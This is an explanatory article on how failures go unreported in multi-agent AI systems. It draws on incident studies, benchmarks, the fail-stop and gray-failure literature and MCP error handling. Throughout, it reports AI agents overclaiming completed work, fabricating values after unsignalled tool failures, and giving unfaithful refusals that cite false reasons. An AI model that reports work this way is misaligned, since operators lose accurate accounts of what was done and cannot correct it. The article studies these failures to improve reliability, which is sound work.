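# Failure reporting and status signalling in multi-agent AI systems

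## What an orchestrated agent system is, and what makes a failure silent

A multi-agent AI system is a set of language models that work on one task together. A language model by itself only produces text. It becomes an agent when ordinary software lets it call tools (a web search, a database query, a program that edits files) and returns the results to it so it can choose a next step. Failure reporting is the part of the system that carries information about a failed step to someone who can act on it, as an error code, a status field or a sentence in the final report. The person who asked for the work often reads only the final report, and if information about a failure doesn't reach it, the report still looks complete.

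In an orchestrated system, one model or program, the orchestrator, divides the task, assigns the parts and combines the results. The model instances that carry out the parts are called subagents. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working example. A lead agent analyses the user's question, makes a plan and starts three to five subagents at once. Each has its own tools and its own context window, the stretch of text a model can work from at one time. The subagents search, judge what they find and return a condensed version, which the lead agent uses to compile an answer. They condense their findings so that the system can cover far more material than one context window could hold, but as a result the lead agent does not receive anything a subagent leaves out.

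The harness is the software around the models. It runs the tool calls, passes messages and stores the record of the run, which engineers call the trace. Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding tools, are harnesses in which a model delegates work by calling a tool that starts a subagent. A trace can be split across several records. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, found that such tools store subagent activity in different ways, and had to merge the subagents' session records into the main transcript before they could measure what the agents had read during a run. The operator is the person responsible for the run, who receives its notices and its final report.

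### Two hundred contracts

Suppose an operator wants to know which of 200 supplier contracts let the supplier raise prices without notice. The orchestrator splits them into four batches of 50 and starts a subagent on each. The third subagent gets contracts 101 to 150. To read each contract, it writes a tool call, a short structured request that names the contract. The harness sends the request to the document store and copies the reply into the subagent's context. The reply contains the contract's text in 38 cases and is empty in the other 12.

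The store wraps the text it returns in a response envelope, a few fields that give the outcome of the call. For the 12 empty replies, the envelope indicates success. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) uses a reply of this kind in its benchmark: `{"status":"ok", "data":null, "message":"Query executed, no rows returned"}`. The paper defines the validity $V_q(z)$ of a reply $z$ to a query $q$ as 1 when the reply holds sound data that can answer the query, and 0 when it does not. When $V_q(z)=0$, the failure is signalled if the envelope indicates it, as with a timeout or a server error, and unsignalled if the envelope keeps a success-like status.

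The subscript $q$ is needed because the same reply can be good for one request and useless for another. "No rows returned" is a good answer when the question is whether the store holds any contract with a given supplier, but not when the request is for the text of contract 112, which the operator knows to exist. An empty reply may mean that there is no such document, that the store could not read it, or that the caller has no permission to see it. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, a study of one personal-assistant system in daily use, describes diagnostic tools that returned empty output because the operating system had blocked them. The diagnosis software logged this output as normal.

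The third subagent then reports "50 reviewed, no problems". The orchestrator's context contains this report but none of the blank replies. The orchestrator adds up the four batches and tells the operator that the system reviewed all 200 contracts, when it actually reviewed 188. The operator could find the error in the trace but has no reason to open it.

Wu counts a failure as silent when its error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. Suresh Babu and Agrawal (2026), in *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems*, call a failure silent when the run returns an incorrect, unsupported, stale or inconsistent result without detection. They define detection as the orchestrator observing a signal and starting a recovery. The contract failure is silent under both definitions. If the orchestrator had noticed the blanks, retried twice,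 given up and then written the same clean report, Suresh Babu and Agrawal would count the failure as detected, but the operator would still not know about it. Wu's definition is therefore better for following a signal all the way to a person. In *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for multi-agent systems, about three quarters of failures triggered no explicit system error.

Older engineering texts use "silent failure" differently. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, has been the field's standard vocabulary since 2004. It reserves the term for a system that delivers no service at all, such as a machine that stops sending messages. The contract system's failure is not silent in this sense, because the system still delivers a full report.

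### Errors, partial results and other outcomes

Avižienis and colleagues distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the moment when the delivered service departs from correct service. In the contract example, the fault might be a line of code in the store that turns a failed read into an empty result. The error is the set of 12 missing texts. The store fails when it delivers the empty replies, and that failure is a fault from the subagent's side, so problems can spread from one component to the next. Programmers also use "error" to mean a failed call together with its message, as does most of the literature on agents.

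The third batch could have gone wrong in several other ways, and each calls for a different sentence in the final report.

| Outcome | What happens in the third batch | What the operator needs to read |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The store times out on 12 contracts and the envelope reports it | Which 12 calls failed, and why |
| Partial result | The subagent returns findings on 38 contracts | 38 of 50 done, with a list of the missing 12 |
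| Substitution | The subagent reads last year's versions of 12 contracts from an archive | Which 12 findings rest on old versions |
| Degraded state | The store serves only the first page of every contract | All findings rest on first pages |
| Refusal | The model declines to read 12 contracts that contain medical data | Which 12 it declined, and the actual reason |
| Stall | The subagent repeats one request for hours, or waits and never returns | No progress on the batch since a given time |

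"Partial" describes an output, while "degraded" describes the condition of a system that still offers part of its service. That condition affects every output for as long as it lasts. Substitution is an action the system takes, often on purpose. Suresh Babu and Agrawal list both "substitute" and "degrade" among the eight recovery actions open to their orchestrator, along with retrying, replanning and escalating. A system that swaps in an archived contract therefore counts this as a recovery. Its count of finished contracts stays at 50, so the operator can't tell from the count that 12 of the answers are based on a different text.

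Recovery also depends on correctly guessing the cause. Suresh Babu and Agrawal distinguish the observable signal, the failure event, and the failure class, which the orchestrator has to infer. A run of 12 blanks in one batch could be a signal. The event is the breach of the expectation that each request returns a contract. The class might be a broken store or a list of wrong contract numbers. Retrying may help with a broken store but will never help with wrong numbers.

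A refusal can also misinform. Sethi and colleagues use the term "unfaithful refusal" for a response that withholds the answer and falsely attributes this to a policy, permission or capability limit. If the third subagent had written that it lacked permission to open 12 contracts, the operator would have the right number but the wrong reason, and would spend time checking access rights unnecessarily. A stalled agent may send no message at all. In the system Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent waited for each set of subagents to finish, so one stuck subagent could block the whole run.

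### Overclaiming and false success

The sentence "50 reviewed, no problems" is an overclaim, Smyth and colleagues' term for a final response that asserts an action or a level of completion contradicted by evidence in the agent's own context. The label doesn't depend on what the model intended or whether the work turned out well. Even if none of the 12 unread contracts contained a price clause, so that "no problems" was true, "50 reviewed" would still be an overclaim. In their experiments, a file counts as touched once a single line unique to it has entered the context, and the 12 contracts don't meet even that lenient standard. If the subagent had written only "no price clauses found", with no claim about coverage, Smyth and colleagues would have labelled the response an omission. They class both omissions and overclaims as misleading, and call a response that discloses the gap an admission.

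False success is a different mismatch, which Advani (2026) defines in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* as a claim of completion that the programmatic state of the environment contradicts. For example, an airline's agent announces a $686 refund, but the airline's database has no record of it. The evidence of this failure is outside the agent, in the system it was supposed to change.

The contract review makes no external changes, so it can produce an overclaim but no false success in Advani's sense. With one more step, the task could also produce a false success without an overclaim. Suppose each subagent marks every contract it has read as "checked" in the store, and the store replies "ok" to every request but saves only some of the marks. A subagent that reports marking 50 contracts would then match its own record, even though the store had saved fewer. Someone reading the trace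 would find no error and would have to query the store to discover it.

The orchestrator's claim about 200 contracts is harder to classify. The blank replies stayed in the third subagent's context, so the orchestrator passed on a false statement that nothing in its own context contradicted. Smyth and colleagues avoid this problem by pooling everything the main agent and its subagents read and judging the final response against all of it. This is the sensible choice from the operator's side, because the operator receives one report and does not care which model instance introduced the mistake.

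### Fail-stop components and gray failure

Computer engineers worked on the same problem long before language models existed, and their cleanest answer was a component that cannot fail silently. Schlichting and Schneider (1983), in *Fail-Stop Processors*, proposed building reliable systems from processors that halt on any internal failure before its effects become visible. A year later, Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* gave three defining properties of a fail-stop processor: it halts instead of making an erroneous change that others could see, any other processor can detect that it has halted, and part of its storage survives the failure and stays readable to the others. A fail-stop subagent would have stopped at the first blank contract, set a visible "failed" flag, and left its finished reviews where another subagent could read them.

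Schneider acknowledged that real processors have none of these properties. His approximation runs the same program on $k+1$ processors and keeps copies of the stored data on $2k+1$. A write goes through only if all $k+1$ programs request the same one. Otherwise the storage processes signal a halt and set a variable named "failed" to true. This behaves like a fail-stop processor unless $k+1$ or more of its parts fail, and no finite amount of hardware can remove that condition. The scheme transfers poorly to subagents. Two copies of a model may word the same finding differently, so disagreement is weak evidence of a failure, and two copies that receive the same blank reply from the same store may well both report "no problems".

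Large cloud systems have had failures that the fail-stop model leaves out. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) draws on incidents in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, in which components kept running but ran badly. In the paper's model, a system provides a service to apps, which may be programs, people or other systems. Inside the system, an observer gathers evidence about the system's health, and a reactor acts on that evidence, for instance by restarting a machine. Gray failure occurs when at least one app finds the system unhealthy while the observer finds it healthy. Differential observability means a disagreement between an app and the observer in either direction.

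| | App observes a healthy system | App observes an unhealthy system |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer: healthy** | No failure, or a latent one | Gray failure |
| **Observer: unhealthy** | Early warning, or a false alarm | Crash or other open failure |

In a simple case, a server's request handler is stuck while a separate module keeps sending heartbeats, the regular messages that show the machine is alive. Clients get no service, but the monitor still receives heartbeats, so the reactor never acts. Huang and colleagues also describe how such failures typically develop. Minor faults stay hidden at first, then users start to have problems while the monitor still reports the system as healthy, and finally the system goes down and the monitor detects the failure. A memory leak, for example, develops this way.

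Spreading work over many components makes a job more likely to encounter a faulty one. If each of a job's $m$ requests takes one of $n$ network switches at random, the chance that a given switch handles at least one of them is $1-\left(\frac{n-1}{n}\right)^m$. With four switches and 20 requests, the chance is 99.7 per cent, so one faulty switch slows nearly every job. In an orchestrated system, the final report draws on every subagent, so a single bad batch always reaches it.

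The contract example only partly fits the definition. If the store is the system and its call statistics are the observer, the observer shows 50 successes out of 50. Had the subagent reported 12 blank contracts, an app would have observed a problem that the observer missed, which is a gray failure. If the system is instead the whole agent system and the operator is its app, the operator reads a clean report, and both the operator and the observer see a healthy system. With 12 contracts unread, this is a latent failure, in the top left cell. It becomes a gray failure when a supplier raises its prices under a clause in one of those contracts.

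### What language models add

In a gray failure, users at least notice that something is wrong. Wu argues that language models can keep even users from noticing, by turning an internal error into coherent, fitting but false output. Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible". In one incident, a model found HTTP error messages where its source material should have been, and wrote the user an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wu contrasts this with gray failure, where the failure detector gets too little signal, whereas a fail-plausible system gives the human a false one. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a follow-up, builds an automatic observer that reads what the system produces each day, because the false content appears there.

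A conventional script that searches contracts for a phrase behaves differently on a blank reply. It tries to search an empty value, then raises an exception and stops, or returns an error code to the program that called it. A programmer can defeat this by writing code that skips blanks. Conventional software can also fabricate results, as in a case Wu documents where a fallback in plain shell script, with no model involved, sent out leftover headings as if they were a weekly review. But someone has to write the code that does this, and anyone can later find and remove it. A language model can produce a fluent summary of 38 contracts and 12 blanks as readily as of 50 contracts without such code, because it accepts any text as input. The result also varies, and Sethi and colleagues got both honest reports and invented values in response to the same types of failed reply.

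The same flexibility can also help. A model that receives a clear error can explain it, choose another route or ask for help, none of which a crashed script can do. Anthropic found that telling an agent when a tool is failing, and letting it adapt, "works surprisingly well". The third subagent received no such notice, since the envelope around each of its 12 blank contracts was marked "ok".

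## Where error signals are lost between a tool and the operator

In the contract review, the document store never reported its 12 failed reads. For the operator to learn of them, the store's code would have had to raise an error and encode it in a message, and the subagent would have had to receive the message and interpret it correctly. The subagent would then have had to keep the error in its summary, the orchestrator to relay it, and the operator to read it. A signal can be lost at any of these seven steps, and sometimes a false message replaces it.

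### Seven steps from the tool to the reader

A program signals an error by raising an exception, which interrupts normal execution until some other code handles it. Code "swallows" an exception when it catches one and carries on regardless. In the personal-assistant system that Wu studied, an automated tool added a validation step to eight job scripts but left out the import statement that the step needed, so the step failed in all eight. A guard in each script swallowed the exception, so the jobs ran without the validation and every test still passed.

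A program can also drop the cause of an error when it encodes the error. When the system's evening digest failed on two consecutive days, the operator received the alert "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", which means only that one server got a bad reply from another. The digest had failed because the system had stopped calling its main model provider and daytime jobs had used up the fallback provider's free quota. The fallback provider's reply contained this explanation, but one program wrapped the reply in a 502 error, the next never read the body of that error, and the last kept only the code and its standard phrase. Wu considers each of these steps reasonable on its own.

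The receiving program may be checking for a different signal from the one the tool sends. The system's daily self-audit counted only checks with the status "fail". Checks that crashed had the status "error", so the audit left them out and printed "all invariants hold". *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem among AI agents that work for different people or organisations and can reach each other only by message. To avoid deadlocks, the paper's set-up returned a timeout as an informational notice instead of an error. The agents in charge of a task routinely filed the final document while their requests to other agents were still open.

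A model can misread an error that arrives intact. One agent with no working browser tool announced that it had no web access, although it could still fetch pages from the command line. When an agent wrongly reported "no access", the others accepted this and stopped trying. Across more than 2,500 runs, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that fetched a document or queried a source again to check another agent's factual claim. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in a chain of agents, where later stages settled on a confident probability without checking that earlier stages had found any real evidence.

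A summary can leave out an error even if every sentence in it is true. If the orchestrator has asked only about price clauses, the third subagent may answer that question and not mention the 12 timeouts. Shekkizhar and colleagues also observed cases where one agent stated a fact in a message, but neither side entered it in the matching field of its filed record.

Relaying can fail even when every component works as designed. Wu's assistant once saved "task complete" notes in a file whose name the runtime reserved for control. From then on, the runtime instructed the model to reply with a bare acknowledgement if nothing needed attention, and the messaging gateway stripped that acknowledgement from everything it sent. The user wrote to the assistant for 13 hours and got no reply. In another incident, a component couldn't find its registry file, fell back to running without filters and logged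 that it had done so, but nobody read the log entry for five days.

### Twenty-two incidents in one system

The system has run continuously on a single Mac since March 2026. It runs about 40 scheduled jobs, calls models from eight providers and delivers its results through messaging apps. By the end of the study it had 4,286 unit tests, which check small pieces of code, and 827 governance checks, which compare the system with written rules. Twenty-two incidents between 9 April and 2 June 2026 met Wu's three conditions: the failure reached the live system, it continued for a time while all automatic indicators stayed green, and its investigation produced a full written analysis. Wu counted at least 28 separate silent failures within these incidents.

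Wu first sorted the incidents by the program that had failed, but abandoned this because the same mistake kept appearing in unrelated jobs. The final scheme sorts them by how the error escaped notice.

| Class | Incidents | Silence | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Quirks of the environment | 1, plus 6 lesser events | Hours to weeks | An old version of the Mac's command shell disables a watchdog's own alarm |
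| B. Wrong design assumptions | 4 | Days | A program reads model output by line position; the model omits a line and every later field shifts |
| C. Swallowed or diluted errors | 5 | Hours to days | The 502 error that lost its cause |
| D. Chained fabrication | 4 | Hours to days | The invented "platform crisis" |
| E. Omitted steps and blind diagnostics | 8 | Up to 60 days | A finished and tested daily job never runs because nobody added it to the schedule |

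The failures went undetected for between 13 hours and 60 days, and the delay had little to do with how complex the code was. The next test or run soon exposed ordinary coding errors. The failures that stayed hidden for a long time arose between components, where no test ran. In the 60-day case, macOS had blocked both a backup to an external disk and the tools for diagnosing the problem. Wu tested and rejected six explanations before finding the cause in the operating system's log. In Wu's experience, detecting a silent failure takes ten to a hundred times as long as repairing it.

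### How an error message became a "platform crisis"

The invented crisis at Hugging Face began in a nightly job that reads about 290 notes and looks for connections between them. In the first stage, a model extracts noteworthy signals, and in the second, a model combines them into a digest. On one run, a malformed character in some scraped text cut a request off halfway, and the server rejected it with an HTTP 400 error. The first stage's logging function wrote its diagnostics to standard output, which the calling program captured as data, so the cache filled with "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" instead of signals. The second model, instructed to find themes in these entries, wrote its confident analysis, and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest.

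This is the fail-plausible behaviour that Wu describes, in which an internal error turns into believable false output. A garbled digest would have alerted the user, and a fluent one on an unrelated subject might have too. Wu regards this as a fault of the system more than of the model, which did what models normally do with the text in their context. The case differs from fabrication after a failed tool call because the second model had made no call and nothing in its input indicated that the text came from a log.

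The repair supports Wu's view, because a single change, making the script send diagnostics to a separate error channel, stopped the whole chain of failures. Wu divides the causes of nearly every incident into a trigger, an amplifier that spreads the problem and a concealer that hides it. Here the trigger was the malformed character, and the amplifier was the logging function that wrote into the data channel. New triggers will always turn up, but a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers. Wu traces every recurrence in the study to a repair that dealt only with the trigger. In one case, an error that Wu had fixed in one script came back in eight others two days later.

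In another class D incident, the system stored one of its own alerts in the chat history as an ordinary message. Thirty-six minutes later the user asked an unrelated question, and the model replied with instructions for changing the Mac's disk permissions. In a third incident, a model received an accurate list of research papers relevant to the user's project, with no label explaining what the list was for, and falsely announced that the project had been publicly released.

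### Who noticed, and what the checks caught

People found about 70 per cent of the silent failures by reading the system's output and noticing something odd, such as a shallow or missing digest. Unit tests found almost none, partly because a failure that a test catches never becomes a silent incident. Wu now spends 30 minutes a week reading the output as an ordinary user would, with no coding allowed.

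Partway through the study, Wu audited the governance checks against the first 15 incidents. The checks in place before each incident could not have prevented any of the 15, and would have given a partial early warning of two. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered that kind of failure. Wu judged that the guards added after each incident would block the same kind of failure in future at least half-way for 13 of the 15, or 87 per cent. This figure is an assessment of the guards for each incident, not the share of later regressions that the checks stopped.

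Wu concludes that audits prevent repeat failures but don't predict new ones. The first claim is well supported. The zero figure is weaker evidence for the second than it looks, because it is subject to the same selection effect as the unit-test figure. If a check had caught a problem in advance, there would have been no incident to audit.

Sixty-seven checks stored their code in a field with a different name from the one the audit program read. For months, the program ran an empty string in place of each check and recorded a pass. Wu discovered the problem by deliberately breaking a rule to confirm that a new check would catch it, and the check passed. Wu now requires every new check to catch a deliberate violation before relying on it.

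During an outage of the messaging gateway, a quiet-hours filter suppressed both alert channels, including the one meant for emergencies. A process that was supposed to keep the gateway running logged a warning but didn't alert anyone, and a restart script reported success without checking whether the gateway worked. Wu concluded that alerts about a component must use a channel that doesn't depend on that component.

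These figures describe one system with one unusually attentive operator, so the 70 per cent may not carry over to others. Wu classified the incidents with Claude, Anthropic's model, which had also drafted the paper and helped to build the system. No independent person repeated the classification, and Wu admits that reasonable observers might classify two or three incidents differently. Failures that nobody had noticed by June 2026 are missing, so the longest real silence may well exceed 60 days.

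### Studies of many systems

Broader studies can show whether error signals are also lost in other systems, although most of them count something different. For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected 1,642 traces from seven multi-agent frameworks that worked on coding, mathematics and general tasks. Six experts read about 150 of the traces closely and derived a list of 14 failure modes, known as MAST. Three annotators then applied the list and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. OpenAI's o1 model labelled the full set, with a kappa of 0.77 against the human labels.

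One of the 14 modes is information withholding. In one trace, a Phone Agent had the required username format but didn't pass it to the Supervisor Agent, which didn't request it. The supervisor repeatedly tried to log in, and the task failed. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) lists this mode at 0.8 per cent and ignoring another agent's input at 1.9 per cent, compared with 15.7 per cent for repeating steps. The paper presents these figures as results from its own traces, but several match those of Cemri and colleagues to the decimal, so they are probably the same measurements.

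Warnings may get lost more often than these small shares suggest. Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run that misses its objective, so their count may leave out silent failures, where the task appears to be done. The percentages also describe systems from early 2025, which used models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of three, five or seven open-weight models debate questions from medicine, finance, ethics, programming and other fields for up to five rounds. After the first round, each agent saw the others' answers, explanations and stated confidence. Of 7,300 debates, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and the study analyses the 3,211 of those that ran for more than one round.

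In 300 of these debates (9 per cent), agents ignored a relevant tool result or piece of evidence, or the agent that had it didn't share it. The label covers both cases, so the number of unshared results is unknown. A separate label for poor information sharing applies to only 29 debates. Far more often, every agent could read the information but it had no effect. Agents ignored a useful correction, test result or warning in 494 debates (15 per cent), and kept to a wrong framing after a correction in 1,993 (62 per cent).

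Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates. Errors in using tools and evidence occurred in 39 per cent of these and 38 per cent of the failed debates, but failures to recover from an error occurred in 37 per cent of the successful debates and 94 per cent of the failed ones. The labelling model was not given the outcome of the successful debates, while its instructions for the others presupposed a failure, so only large differences, like the one in recovery, are informative. After agreeing too early, agents were 2.8 times as likely as otherwise to ignore a later tool result.

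Evidence reaches other agents more easily in a debate than in an orchestrated system, because every debating agent reads every answer. In the contract review, the other three subagents never see the third one's blank replies. The set-up of Shekkizhar and colleagues is closer to the contract review, with each agent's files and tools in a separate container, and it produced a reporting failure that the debates could not. An agent in an antitrust case stated that it had not reviewed an expert report and a spreadsheet "because not provided". Agents listed in its directory had both files, but it had never contacted them. The operator would learn that the files had not been reviewed but would get the wrong reason. Shekkizhar and colleagues used current models, but they claim only that such failures occur, not how often.

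### The arithmetic of relaying

If each handover independently preserves a warning with probability $p$, the warning survives $n$ handovers with probability $p^n$. A warning about unread contracts might go through four: from the tool's reply into the subagent's notes, from the notes into its summary, from the summary into the final report, and from the report to the reader. With $p=0.9$, which looks adequate for a single handover, the warning reaches the reader only about 66 per cent of the time ($0.9^4\approx 0.66$). With $p=0.99$, it does so about 96 per cent of the time.

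Independence between handovers is a strong assumption, and more or fewer warnings can arrive than it predicts. Suppose that half of all warnings concern crashes, which the models always pass on, and half concern minor gaps, which each model passes on with probability 0.8. The average for a single handover is still 0.9. After four handovers, 70 per cent of all warnings arrive, slightly more than the 66 per cent the simple formula gives, but only 41 per cent of the warnings about minor gaps arrive. Fewer warnings arrive than the formula gives if every rewording weakens the message. For example, "Twelve contracts timed out" becomes "some documents had access issues", which the next model is more likely to drop. If the probability of passing a warning on falls from 0.9 to 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75 along the chain, 46 per cent arrive.

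Liu (2026), in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems*, counted how many of a message's key points the receiving agent understood after a single handover. Over 1,667 trials for each type of message, the receiving agent understood 87 per cent of the points when the sending agent rewrote technical material for marketing, 86 per cent when it compressed data, and 96 per cent when it passed on instructions. If these rates held over four independent handovers, between 54 and 85 per cent of the points would reach the last agent. Liu counted key points of every kind, and caveats might be lost more often than the average point.

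### Does disorder grow by a law?

Liu builds a much larger claim on such measurements, the "entropy principle". It holds that disorder in any agent system without outside controls grows exponentially, which would make silent failures inevitable. Liu defines the disorder after $t$ rounds of interaction as

$$S(t)=w_1(1-C)+w_2(1-A)+w_3(1-K),$$

where $C$ is the share of information that survives transmission, $A$ is task accuracy, $K$ is the consistency of knowledge across sessions, and the weights add up to 1. The law is $S(t)=S_0e^{\alpha t}$, with $\alpha$ estimated at 0.0046 per round.

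The definition of $S$ conflicts with the exponential law. $C$, $A$ and $K$ all lie between 0 and 1, so $S$ can never exceed 1, but an exponential has no upper limit. With Liu's $\alpha$, disorder grows tenfold in 500 rounds, so a system that starts at 0.1 would reach 1, the point where no information gets through, every task fails and no knowledge is consistent. Liu describes this as the stage at which visible failures become frequent. The curves in the same paper use an $\alpha$ of 0.040 for an unprotected system, which shortens the doubling time from about 150 rounds to 17.

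Liu's data on longer chains of agents suggest a simpler rule. The last column of this table is calculated from Liu's figures, with the direct transfer as the starting point.

| Hops | Data still consistent | Implied survival per added hop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct) | 100% | – |
| 2 | 87.4% | 0.87 |
| 3 | 74.1% | 0.86 |
| 5 | 51.8% | 0.85 |
| 10 | 23.5% | 0.85 |

The survival rate hardly changes from hop to hop, as the formula $p^n$ assumes. Under that formula, the total loss rises quickly at first and then levels off because less remains to lose. Exponential growth in disorder would require each step to add more disorder than the one before, but Liu's chains lost about 13 percentage points at each of the first two added hops and fewer than 6 per hop between the fifth and the tenth.

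Hops differ from rounds, so a system might still decay over weeks of use. Liu reports that agents' adherence to established rules fell from 94 per cent in their first ten sessions to 61 per cent in sessions 180 to 200, but these two points fit a straight line as well as an exponential. Liu also states that an exponential fits the disorder data closely, with an $R^2$ above 0.95, but doesn't publish the data series.

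Other results count against a general law. Liu's argument rests on 22 properties of agent systems, including that more complex systems degrade faster. But when agents read and wrote the same data at once, corruption fell from 34 to 7 per cent as the number of agents rose from two to ten. All key points also survived in every type of relay when the receiving agent had to confirm each message under a protocol Liu designed. Liu has an interest in that result, but if it is sound, losses between agents depend on how people build the handover, and the exponential law does not help explain them.

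### Fields that code copies

The calculation for relayed messages applies when a model rewrites the message at each handover. Suppose instead that the harness records the numbers of the 12 unread contracts in a field of the third subagent's result, and ordinary code copies this field into the final report. The code copies the field regardless of its content, so its $p$ is practically 1, and $1^n$ is 1 for a chain of any length. Liu similarly distinguishes "memory gates", rules in a prompt that can drop out of a model's context, from "physical gates", programs that run outside the model every time.

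This works only if code copies the whole field. The 502 error lost its cause in ordinary code, where each program built a new error from part of the old one. Copying also can't help at the first step if the store marks a blank reply "ok" and leaves the field empty, or at the last step, where an operator may overlook a correct field.

When code loses a signal, it loses it every time. The audit that counted only "fail" missed every "error", so a single planted error would have exposed the fault. A model that drops one warning in ten is harder to catch, because a tester would need 29 trials for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one dropped warning, and 299 if the model dropped one in a hundred.

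## Signalling failure when a tool returns

The document store marks its 12 blank replies "ok", so either the third subagent has to detect that they are blank or the harness has to do so before the model reads them.

Suppose the subagent asks for the notice period in contract 112. None of the six replies below answers the question, but only the timeout reports an error.

```
Timeout    {"status":"error", "code":504, "message":"No reply after 30 s"}
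Empty      {"status":"ok", "data":null}
Redacted   {"status":"ok", "data":{"notice":"[REDACTED]"}}
Stale      {"status":"ok", "data":{"notice":"90 days", "version":"2024"}}
Truncated  {"status":"ok", "data":{"clause":"The supplier may raise pri
Corrupted  {"status":"ok", "data":{"notice":"#Zx!!"}}
```

The stale reply is the hardest to recognise. "90 days" is a well-formed answer, and the version field helps only a reader who knows that a newer version exists. *Tools Fail* (2024), an early study of such errors, pointed out that most methods assumed a faulty tool would give an explicit signal. In *ToolRobustBench*, Zheng, Wu and Chang (2026) perturbed tool descriptions, user requests, tool outputs and the runtime environment in 15,456 test cases on seven models, and found that perturbed outputs hurt performance most.

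### The error flag in Model Context Protocol

Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard through which servers offer tools to language models. Its current revision dates from 28 July 2026 and, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), follows one from November 2025. The specification page on tool calls, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), defines two kinds of error, shown here in shortened form:

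```
Protocol error        {"id":3, "error":{"code":-32602, "message":"Unknown tool"}}
Tool execution error  {"id":4, "result":{"resultType":"complete", "isError":true,
                       "content":[{"type":"text", "text":"Read timed out"}]}}
```

A protocol error usually means that the request itself was wrong, such as when it names a tool that doesn't exist, and the server sends the error in place of a result. A tool execution error means that the tool received the request but could not carry it out. The server then sends an ordinary result with the flag `isError` set to true. The word "complete" in that result means only that the server isn't waiting for more input, so a harness that treats it as a success marker will miss the error.

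The difference matters because the model may receive only tool execution errors. Under the specification, the client (the harness's end of the connection) should pass these errors to the model and may also pass on protocol errors. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a guide to the official TypeScript library, is stricter and describes a protocol error as one that never reaches the model. An accepted Model Context Protocol proposal reclassified invalid arguments as tool execution errors so that the model could receive the message and correct its call.

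MCP cannot force a tool to set the `isError` flag. If the tool's code throws an exception, the TypeScript library catches it and returns a result with `isError: true` and the exception's message. If the code catches a failed read itself and returns an empty value, nothing sets the flag. The PHP library's reference page, Model Context Protocol's *CallToolResult implements ResultInterface*, states that a missing flag counts as success. The contract store could therefore send all 12 blank replies over MCP as successful results.

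### Eight kinds of failed reply

Sethi and colleagues measured how much an explicit error changes a model's answer. Their 1,024 test items combine 16 fictional internal systems, including banking, personnel records and flight status, with eight types of failed reply, and each combination has eight questions. Every question asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply, such as an account balance. The test harness forced a tool call on the first turn, allowed more calls on the next two turns and then forbade them. Within each item, every call returned the same unusable reply, so retrying could not help.

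A judging model then gave each answer one of four labels. If the tool returns `#Zx!!` as a balance, an honest report withholds the balance and blames the unreadable reply. An unfaithful refusal withholds it for a false reason. A hedged answer gives a value with a warning, and a fabrication gives one without. The dishonest rate is

$$\mathrm{DR}=\frac{N_F+N_U}{N},$$

where $N_F$ is the number of fabrications, $N_U$ the number of unfaithful refusals and $N$ the number of trials. Hedged answers do not count as dishonest, but this hardly affects the results, because the judge found only one in 5,111 responses.

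Sethi and colleagues left 336 items out of the main analysis because their questions asked for something the tool did not offer, so a refusal that gave this reason would have been accurate. This left 688 items, 86 for each type of failure. The main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "deployment" prompt told it to base its answer on the value the tool returned, while a "neutral" prompt gave no instruction about tool output.

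| Type of reply | Envelope | Dishonest, neutral prompt | Dishonest, deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Timeout | error | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Redacted | ok | 30.2% | 45.3% |
| Corrupted | ok | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Stale | ok | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Requested field missing | ok | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty | ok | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Truncated | ok | 8.1% | 3.5% |

Under the deployment prompt, 97 of 688 answers (14.10 per cent) were dishonest. All but one were fabrications, and all followed a reply marked "ok". The average rate for these unsignalled failures is 18.8 per cent; the much-quoted 45.3 per cent is for the worst type only. A redacted or corrupted reply has something in the field where the answer should be, and the model often passes it on. Sethi and colleagues count both "The balance is [REDACTED]" and an invented $4,182.30 as fabrications, although a reader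 would spot the problem only in the first. The blank contracts most resemble the empty type, which has one of the lower rates.

The zero for signalled failures comes from 172 short exchanges about a single value. In other tests, agents sometimes continued after an explicit error. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026), agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3 per cent of trials, and a plausible but wrong value in 58.8 per cent. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports confident fabrication in 6 to 26 per cent of runs with a faulty tool. Agents fabricated when they accepted bad data as soon as they received it, before any retry, which suggests that the tool's reply has to be checked before the model reads it.

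### Declaring OK or FAILED

Developers often build agents with a framework, a software kit that comes with its own prompt. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine frameworks and found that none specified what a model should do when a tool returns an error or an unusable result. They tested three of these prompts. The rate of dishonesty was 24.67 per cent with CrewAI's, 13.41 per cent with LlamaIndex's and 12.06 per cent with smolagents'. CrewAI's prompt has the most strongly worded requirement for a final answer.

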